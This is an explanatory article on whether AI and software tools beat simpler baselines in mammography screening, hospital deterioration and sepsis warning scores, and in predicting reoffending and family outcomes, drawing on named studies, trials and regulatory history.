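In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection (CAD) system made by R2 Technology. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a scan so that a radiologist can look at them again. Mammograms were still on film, so the machine scanned each one with a laser, searched the digital copy for signs of cancer and showed its marks on a monitor. The radiologist read the film unaided before switching on the marks.

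The agency had reason to expect a benefit. The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers found by routine screening, radiologists miss another 20. About half of the missed cancers look benign, and radiologists overlook the rest. In R2's own studies of ImageChecker, on more than 40,000 mammograms, detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, so the software's marks seemed to recover most of the overlooked ones. The FDA's advisory panel unanimously backed the product, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

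ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, which took just over six months according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. But the early studies of CAD tested it in the laboratory on selected mammograms, as Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) later pointed out in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Those studies couldn't show whether radiologists in ordinary clinics, where nearly every woman is healthy, would find more cancers with CAD's marks than without them, how many more healthy women would be frightened by a false alarm, or whether anyone would live longer.

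The evidence for a rival product, approved in 2002, had similar gaps. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, describes two studies. In the first, the program marked a lesion worth acting on in 23% of mammograms that radiologists had read as normal, all from women who were later found to have cancer. The second tested for false alarms by having ten radiologists read screening exams with and without the program. The maker offered the product as an alternative to a second human reader, but neither study compared it with one.

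Even after CAD was approved, American radiologists used it little, on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Under a law Congress passed in 2000, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying an extra $15 in April 2001 when a clinic converted film mammograms to digital form, according to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary for the device industry. Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software on 74% of the scheme's screening mammograms. Joshua Fenton, a doctor at the University of California, Davis, who studied this growth, said that use "skyrocketed" after Congress required coverage, despite doubts about safety and effectiveness, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*.

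### Two studies of ordinary clinics

Fenton's team published a study of CAD in working clinics in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 mammography facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after.

The seven facilities sent many more healthy women for further tests after they adopted CAD. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. For every 10,000 mammograms, there were about 310 more women called back, 29 more biopsies and 0.5 more cancers detected.

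The kind of cancer the facilities found may also have changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, and many cases would never become dangerous. After the facilities adopted CAD, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers they detected. This may be because the software was good at spotting the specks of calcium that often accompany DCIS.

Only 156 women screened with CAD in the study had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could have been due to chance. Fenton's team calculated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms, half read with CAD and half without. The study also tested only one product, ImageChecker, which radiologists at the seven facilities had used for 18 months on average. Not everyone accepted the result. In the AuntMinnie article *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's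 sensitivity*, a radiologist named Gromet reported that CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in women called back.

Lehman and colleagues came close to that number. They collected 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, and linked them to cancer registries to find the cancers the radiologists had missed. The radiologists used CAD in about four in five readings.

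| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women called back per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 | 91 | 87 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

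The two studies had different results for false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the CAD marks by the later period. In both studies, CAD did not raise the number of cancers found. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the later study's result, so inexperience with CAD doesn't explain that result.

CAD may even have made some radiologists worse at detecting cancer. Among the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The study also didn't randomly assign which mammograms were read with CAD, and clinics might have used it more often on difficult cases. The overall finding of no benefit is more secure, since the team adjusted for differences between the women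 and found the same pattern across age groups and breast densities.

By then CAD was routine. Medicare paid about $7 for each exam and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. That is plausible, since their other figures imply about 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD, or roughly $15 each. Insurers have since changed how they pay. A billing code listed by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mississippi now includes CAD in the price of a diagnostic mammogram, whether or not the radiologist uses it.

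### Why success in tests did not carry over

The main reason is that cancer is rare in screening. Researchers often fill a test set with cancers to measure sensitivity without collecting hundreds of thousands of images. In a clinic, radiologists find only four or five cancers in every 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, a 20% increase in cancers found. This would mean one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and to find it the radiologist would have to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

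Radiologists who take the false marks seriously will call back many healthy women, as happened in the facilities that Fenton's team studied, but those who dismiss nearly all of the false marks will probably dismiss some correct marks too. A program can therefore mark a cancer correctly, which counts as a success in a laboratory test, without changing what happens to the patient.

Radiologists may also relax when the software marks nothing. Patient Care Online reported a study in which radiologists read the same kinds of cases with and without CAD. Of the visible cancerous masses the software marked, they caught about 83% with or without CAD. Of those it left unmarked, they caught 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. R2 instructed radiologists to finish reading before seeing any marks, which should have prevented this, but a busy radiologist who expects a second check may read less carefully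 the first time.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided most of these problems by testing AI within a working screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Double reading is standard in European screening and finds more small cancers than reading by a single radiologist, so the trial compared AI-supported reading with a strong existing method.

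The software also did more than CAD. It sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported early results of 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found, without more false positives.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

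| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

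The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. A health service short of radiologists might reasonably accept that risk for a 44% cut in reading work, especially as the most likely effect is a small improvement.

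Sensitivity was higher with AI than with two radiologists, a statistically significant difference, and reading the mammograms took less staff time. The difference held across ages and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hardest to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

#### Overdiagnosis and deaths

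The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret than it looks. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872. With the published rates, these imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other.

The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the remaining 65 must have been cancers that would not have been found during follow-up without AI. Some would have grown and caused symptoms later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Detecting others that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, which can lead to unnecessary surgery, radiotherapy and years of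 worry.

Overdiagnosis also makes a screening method look more sensitive, because each harmless cancer it finds counts as a correct detection. If all 65 had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

That extreme case is unlikely. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones such as DCIS, whereas CAD had mostly found more DCIS. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were large or had grown into nearby tissue (38 against 48). The researchers didn't test whether chance could explain these differences. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women next time.

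MASAI doesn't show whether AI prevents deaths. Breast cancer can take many years to kill, and screening trials need very large groups and long follow-up to detect a difference in deaths. Counting interval cancers is a sensible substitute because they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, but fewer interval cancers doesn't guarantee fewer deaths.

#### Other countries

The result may not apply to the United States, where most mammograms have only one reader. Much of the Swedish saving in radiologists' work came from dropping the second reader, so American clinics have far less work to save. Swedish radiologists also called back only about 1.5% of women without cancer, compared with above 8% in the American clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied. An American trial would need to compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone, and measure whether the AI increased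 or reduced these false alarms.

### What screening programmes have done since

MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with reported results when its final analysis came out, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Some screening programmes had already begun to use AI by then, while others are still gathering evidence. Ireland's health service said in October 2026 that it was "exploring" the technology because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

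England launched its own trial in November 2026. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Researchers will assess mammograms at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial's size matters because interval cancers are rare. If the researchers split the women evenly between AI and standard reading and again saw 12% fewer interval cancers, the difference would probably be just large enough to rule out chance.

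Even if AI clearly improved screening, its cost would still matter. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Wang, 2026) modelled 10,000 women aged 50 to 69 who had a mammogram every two years, and estimated their costs and health over 50 years. In the model, replacing one of two radiologists with AI saved about $316,000 and added 15.9 quality-adjusted life years, or about $32 and 14 hours of healthy life per woman.

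Replacing both radiologists with AI added 72 QALYs but cost more and caused more false positives. Compared with double reading, each additional QALY cost $18,743. But a health service that could pair one radiologist with AI should compare AI alone with that cheaper option. Each additional QALY then costs about $30,000, still below the study's $50,000 threshold. The estimates depend most on specificity, which was also the weak point of the early CAD systems. Wang recommends introducing AI in phases and keeping a radiologist involved.

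### What a comparison requirement would have changed in 1998

A requirement to beat unaided radiologists might not have stopped CAD in 1998, because R2 could already cite figures showing that radiologists found almost 88 cancers in 100 with CAD, compared with 80 without it. A useful rule would have had to require a comparison in working clinics.

American regulation has since moved partway toward requiring such evidence. In 2020 the FDA put this type of software in a lower risk class, with special conditions. Makers must now show that a device "improves reader performance in the intended use population", according to the rules reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. This is more than the usual 510(k) standard requires. But makers can meet the condition with a reader study, in which radiologists work through a prepared set of cases, and success in such studies did not carry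 over to clinics the first time.

If Medicare had refused to pay extra for CAD until a study in working clinics showed a benefit, insurers would have avoided much of the later spending. That spending came to roughly $3 billion from 2008 to 2015, if it stayed near $400 million a year. England's new trial, which is about as large as Fenton's team thought necessary, costs about as much as American insurers were spending on CAD every 12 days. A trial in the United States might well cost more, but probably not enough to cancel the savings.

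Nobody knew in 1998 that the benefit would disappear, so we have to judge the harm of waiting as if R2's figures might have been right. American clinics do about 31 million screening mammograms a year, and roughly five women in every 1,000 have a cancer that screening could find. If every clinic had used CAD, catching eight more of every 100 cancers would have meant about 12,000 earlier diagnoses a year, and missing those would have been a serious loss for the women concerned.

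But hardly any clinics used CAD before Medicare paid for it. Even by R2's figures, using CAD on 5% of mammograms would have led to only about 600 earlier diagnoses a year. Clinics doing 5% of the country's screening could also have supplied 750,000 mammograms in about six months, and another year of follow-up would have revealed most of the missed cancers. Researchers who started soon after approval could have had an answer by about the time Medicare began paying.

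A rule that accepted only superior accuracy might have delayed one worthwhile use of computer-aided detection (CAD). *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomized trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it. Performance was comparable, according to AuntMinnie. A country with double reading and too few radiologists could have benefited from replacing the second reader with CAD, even though this found no more cancers.

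Less income from CAD might also have slowed the development of better software. This is hard to assess, but the payments didn't depend on whether a program helped radiologists find cancer, so they gave makers little reason to make their programs better at this.

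## Hospital warning scores with and without AI

AI that monitors hospital patients for signs of decline is an alternative to warning scores, which a nurse can work out on paper. Warning scores are a simpler method to compare AI with than the trained radiologists who read mammograms. Some patients on ordinary wards become dangerously ill within hours, and those who reach intensive care late are more likely to die. A warning score combines routine measurements such as pulse and blood pressure into one number. When the number passes a cut-off, staff call a doctor or a rapid response team, a group with intensive-care skills who come to the bedside.

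### Scoring a patient by hand

The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. A nurse takes seven observations, looks up the points for each on a chart and adds them. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more calls for an emergency response. The last column of this table shows the scores for an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman with a chest infection.

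| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 (2 points) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 94% (1 point) |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | No (0 points) |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4 (1 point) |
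| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 108 (1 point) |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 104 (1 point) |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Not fully alert | Alert (0 points) |

Her total is 6, enough for an urgent review, although none of her readings is alarming alone. Suppose the nurse gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 96%. She loses the point for low saturation but gains two for needing oxygen, and her new total of 7 is enough for an emergency response.

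NEWS uses only the latest reading of each vital sign, so a patient whose breathing rate had climbed from 12 to 20 in a few hours would score nothing for it. It also leaves out age and blood tests. The same is true of NEWS2, the revised version that hospitals use for adults across the NHS in England. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 produces many false positives. An AI program connected to the patient's electronic record could use the missing information, which is a good reason to expect it to do better.

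### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health hospitals between 2019 and 2023. It counted a patient as a true case if, within 24 hours of a score, the patient died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care. This happened in 4.6% of stays.

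Three of the six scores were points scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were commercial AI products: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. AgileMD sells eCARTv5, which uses gradient boosting. This method adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The Epic Deterioration Index is made by Epic Systems, whose electronic records covered 48% of American acute-care hospital beds in 2022.

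To compare false alarms fairly, the researchers matched each score's cut-offs to those of NEWS. They set the moderate cut-off to catch about the same share of true cases as a NEWS of 5, and the high cut-off to correctly rule out the same share of non-cases as a NEWS of 7. Each alarm count below is 1 divided by the published predictive value, so it includes the correct alarm.

| Score | Uses AI | AUROC | Alarms per true case, moderate cut-off | Alarms per true case, high cut-off | Sensitivity, high cut-off |
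|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Yes | 0.895 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 42.5% |
| NEWS2 | No | 0.831 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 30.5% |
| NEWS | No | 0.829 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 31.5% |
| Rothman Index | Yes | 0.828 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 27.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Yes | 0.808 | 15.9 | 6.9 | 24.2% |
| MEWS | No | 0.757 | 12.2 | 5.9 | 27.6% |

The paper's abstract lists an AUROC of 0.831 for NEWS, but its results table lists that figure for NEWS2. The two scores were statistically indistinguishable. eCARTv5 came first at all seven hospitals. At the moderate cut-off, it would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS over the whole study and missed 66 more who deteriorated. At the high cut-off, it would have flagged 4,809 fewer patients than NEWS and caught 1,473 more who deteriorated.

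The other two AI products did no better than NEWS, the paper chart. The Rothman Index tied with NEWS on AUROC but raised more false alarms at the matched cut-offs. The Epic index had a lower AUROC than NEWS at every hospital. At the high cut-off, it did worse than MEWS, a 2001 formula with a lower AUROC. Its median warning time at that cut-off was only one hour, compared with eight for NEWS and 11 for eCARTv5, counting a missed case as zero.

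*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* discloses that two of its nine authors have a financial interest in eCART, the best-performing score. Dana Edelson owns part of AgileMD, and she and Matthew Churpek hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties from it through the University of Chicago. Churpek also helped analyse the data. The other seven authors, most of them at Yale, declared no conflicts.

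The design gave eCARTv5 one small advantage. The researchers calculated its scores, like the points scores, from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores came from live use. Stored records are tidier because staff have corrected errors and filled in late entries. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* and found an AUROC of 0.825 from stored data and 0.817 live. That difference of 0.008 is far too small to explain eCARTv5's lead at Yale.

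The same paper tested eCARTv5 on about 1.8 million past admissions at 21 hospitals that had not supplied its training data, and then in shadow running on 206,000 new admissions, where it scored 0.828 and NEWS scored 0.767. Both figures are lower than at Yale, partly because the main analysis counted every score from each stay, whereas the Yale study drew one at random. The inventors of eCART led this study too, but eCART has now outscored NEWS in several health systems.

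The finding that Epic's index performed worse than NEWS is less certain. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies, at the universities of Minnesota, Michigan and Vanderbilt, and the Epic index appeared to perform better than NEWS in two of them. They suggest that the Vanderbilt study may have favoured Epic by counting calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, since staff who could see the Epic score might have called the team because of it.

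### Epic's sepsis model

Epic also sells a model that predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than Epic's own figure. The model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were caught by the model but missed by clinicians.

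Epic and the University of Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It also uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Three teams published tests of it in 2026. Each reported two AUROCs, one calculated with a single prediction per hospital stay and the other with the successive predictions made during the stay.

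| Study | Set-up | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Live use in four health systems, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Shadow running at Mass General Brigham, retrained locally | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Shadow running at Tufts Medicine, not retrained | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

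In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital stays, and the new version performed better at every site and cut-off. The results may overstate how well the new version predicts sepsis, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis patients, staff would have had to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours.

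*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two kinds of AUROC differ so much. The model issues a new score every 15 minutes. The per-stay analysis took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. But a nurse gets the alerts one at a time, without knowing which eight hours matter. The model raised six false alerts for every true one by the per-stay method, and 24 when each prediction was judged separately. The team also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alarm fatigue. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

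*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the model's AUROC depends on which patients are in the sample. Two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the per-stay AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. It was also 0.75 when the analysis included only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate blood test, since ordering one often means the doctor already suspects sepsis. Part of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore come from the doctors' own suspicions.

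None of the three teams ran NEWS on the same patients. Wong and colleagues say the new version outperforms simple bedside scores, but they base this on other research. They also say its AUROC is generally lower than the published figures for three sepsis models from university hospitals, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch. Those figures come from different patients, so they can't be used to rank the models.

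### How hospitals adopted them without a comparison

Epic's records software comes with a warning score, so hospitals that use it don't need to look for one. Epic has also given hospitals incentives to use its algorithms, according to Edelson and colleagues. Most hospitals had no data comparing these algorithms with alternatives. Nobody had published a peer-reviewed account of how Epic built and tested its deterioration index. For the second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues had to cite an online meeting with Epic's staff as the source for the company's accuracy figures.

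Regulators did little to fill the gap. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law, provided clinicians can check the reasoning behind its advice. In 2022 the FDA clarified that software is a medical device if it searches records for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. By 2024 the agency had cleared only two general warning scores, the Rothman Index and eCARTv5. The Epic index, the most widely available, had never gone through formal review. Clearance also doesn't mean that a score beats NEWS. Innolitics lists eCARTv5's June 2024 clearance as a finding of substantial equivalence, the ordinary 510(k) standard.

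Hospitals may keep using a warning score after a better one becomes available. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, which performed worse at all four health systems in the 2026 study.

Yale New Haven Health had previously used two warning scores, which led to complaints of alarm fatigue and had no measurable benefit. It says it chose eCART for its seven hospitals because of the study comparing six warning scores.

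### Whether better ranking saves lives

A more accurate score helps patients only if it changes their care, which it may not do if staff already know they are getting worse. Most studies of patient outcomes compare death rates before and after a hospital introduced a score, so they can't separate the score's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

*Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, by Edelson, Rhodes and colleagues, reports a before-and-after study of eCART at Yale. Among patients whose score stayed high for at least an hour, deaths fell from 12.1% in the year before to 10.3% in the year after, which the researchers count as 270 fewer deaths. But the share of patients with a high score rose from 15.6% to 17.5%. If the additional patients were milder cases, the group's death rate would have fallen even without better care.

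Counting all patients avoids this problem. The rates in *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality* imply that about 2.04% of all patients died before the change and 1.98% after it. That is about 50 fewer deaths than expected among 85,796 stays, which could be due to chance. The true benefit could be larger if Yale was treating sicker patients in the second year, which would also explain why more of them had high scores.

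The Epic Deterioration Index did poorly at Yale, but its outcome results look at least as good. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that connected the index directly to their rapid response teams. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. That is a 24% drop in the odds of death, or 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. The hospitals had also trained their staff, and the share of these patients seen by a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The researchers credit the whole programme for the result.

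*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, an earlier study of the Epic index at Stanford, used a stronger design. It compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert cut-off with patients just below it, who should have been about equally ill. It reports that among 9,938 patients the alerts reduced emergencies (rapid response calls, moves to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the alerts changed care, but it comes from four units in one hospital and applies only to patients near the cut-off.

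When Duke University's hospital automated NEWS, intensive-care transfers and deaths did not fall and nurses suffered from alarm fatigue, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. A score can therefore rank patients fairly well without improving their outcomes, and a score that ranks them slightly worse may still help if a trained team acts on it.

The best evidence that an AI score can save lives comes from a randomised trial of a different product, CONCERN. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, and CONCERN turns the timing and frequency of those checks into an hourly risk score (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised whole hospital units, so only some care teams saw the score (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). Across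 60,893 stays, patients in the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given moment, according to Liu. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it doesn't show whether NEWS with an equally well-organised response would have reduced deaths as much.

AgileMD is sponsoring a trial that will compare eCARTv5 with standard care in a planned 30,000 patients and is due to finish on 31 December 2026, according to Tundra Space's *A Rapid Diagnostic of Risk in Hospitalized Patients*. eCART comes with instructions on what staff should do when a score is high. Unless staff treating the comparison group get similar instructions with their usual score, a lower death rate with eCART could be due to the instructions rather than the AI.

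### Comparing products, not categories

On this evidence, whether AI beats NEWS depends on the product. At Yale, one AI product was much better than NEWS, one had about the same AUROC and one was worse. An average hides these differences. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies in which statistical and machine-learning models had a mean AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for points scores. A hospital that relied on that average might have bought the Epic index. On Yale's figures, it would then have replaced a free score with one that raised about 50% more alarms per true case at the moderate cut-off.

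Results can differ just as much between versions of one product. In the 21-hospital study, an older version of eCART scored 0.775, barely ahead of NEWS at 0.766, and in one of the three health systems it scored below NEWS, 0.754 to 0.808. Hospitals can't assume a new version will keep eCARTv5's lead.

A requirement to compare AI warning scores with non-AI ones would therefore have to apply to each product and each major version. Testing accuracy this way would take little work, because hospitals already store the vital signs needed to calculate NEWS for past patients. Edelson and colleagues recommend NEWS as the standard comparator because it is public, performs well and has fixed cut-offs that other scores can match.

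## Predicting reoffending, hardship and school dropout

Courts and schools use scores to predict what people will do over several years, which is harder than predicting whether a hospital patient will get worse in the next day. A short formula is a useful baseline for these scores, as NEWS is for hospital AI. Researchers have tested complex models of reoffending, family hardship and school dropout against simpler methods and found small gains or none. Other studies have found that algorithms predict much better than people do, which is compatible with these results because a short formula can beat people too.

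### COMPAS and a formula with two facts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, such as whether a parent has ever been to prison, and the program returns risk scores from 1 to 10. By 2018 courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders.

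That year Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with people who had no experience of criminal justice. They used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and recruited 400 people online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each description gave seven facts, including the defendant's sex, age and criminal history.

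Participants were right 62% of the time on average, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that when Dressel and Farid pooled the guesses about each defendant, the crowd was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dressel and Farid also built a formula from the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A formula using all seven facts did no better, at 66.6%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. A team led by Cynthia Rudin at Duke University had already matched COMPAS with a few rules based on age, sex and previous convictions.

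About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS improved on that by 13 percentage points and the two-fact formula by 15. The long questionnaire may have other uses, such as planning a defendant's treatment, but it didn't make these predictions more accurate.

### Thousands of variables against four

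COMPAS is an old product, so a better model might have predicted more accurately from similar information. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this possibility on family life, using a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000 through interviews, home visits and tests up to age nine. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

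The organisers released the outcomes for half the families, so that teams could train their models, and kept back the rest for testing. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe the results from 160 teams. They scored each model by its R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error ÷ the squared error from always guessing the average)

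An R² of 0 means the model is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship (trouble affording basic needs), and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model's typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average at an R² of 0.2, and less than 3% smaller at 0.05.

The baseline was a regression, a standard statistical method, using four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The regression was only slightly less accurate than the best model and more accurate than many of the others. Although the teams used very different techniques, their predictions were closer to one another than to the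 actual outcomes.

The Challenge doesn't rule out better results from complex models. Teams learned from the outcomes of only about 2,100 families, or one family for every six variables, and an agency with hundreds of thousands of records might find patterns that they could not. R² also tends to be low for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a reanalysis, notes that only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21% in which a parent or other main carer had been laid off. This makes the R² values for the two outcomes hard to compare. Even a model that gave each family's true risk of eviction would score poorly, because a family with a 20% risk is either evicted or not.

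No amount of data would remove all of the difficulty. A parent's illness when a child is 13 can change the child's grades at 15, but a survey at age nine cannot record it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in depth to find out why such predictions fail, and concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that the causes they found may apply broadly.

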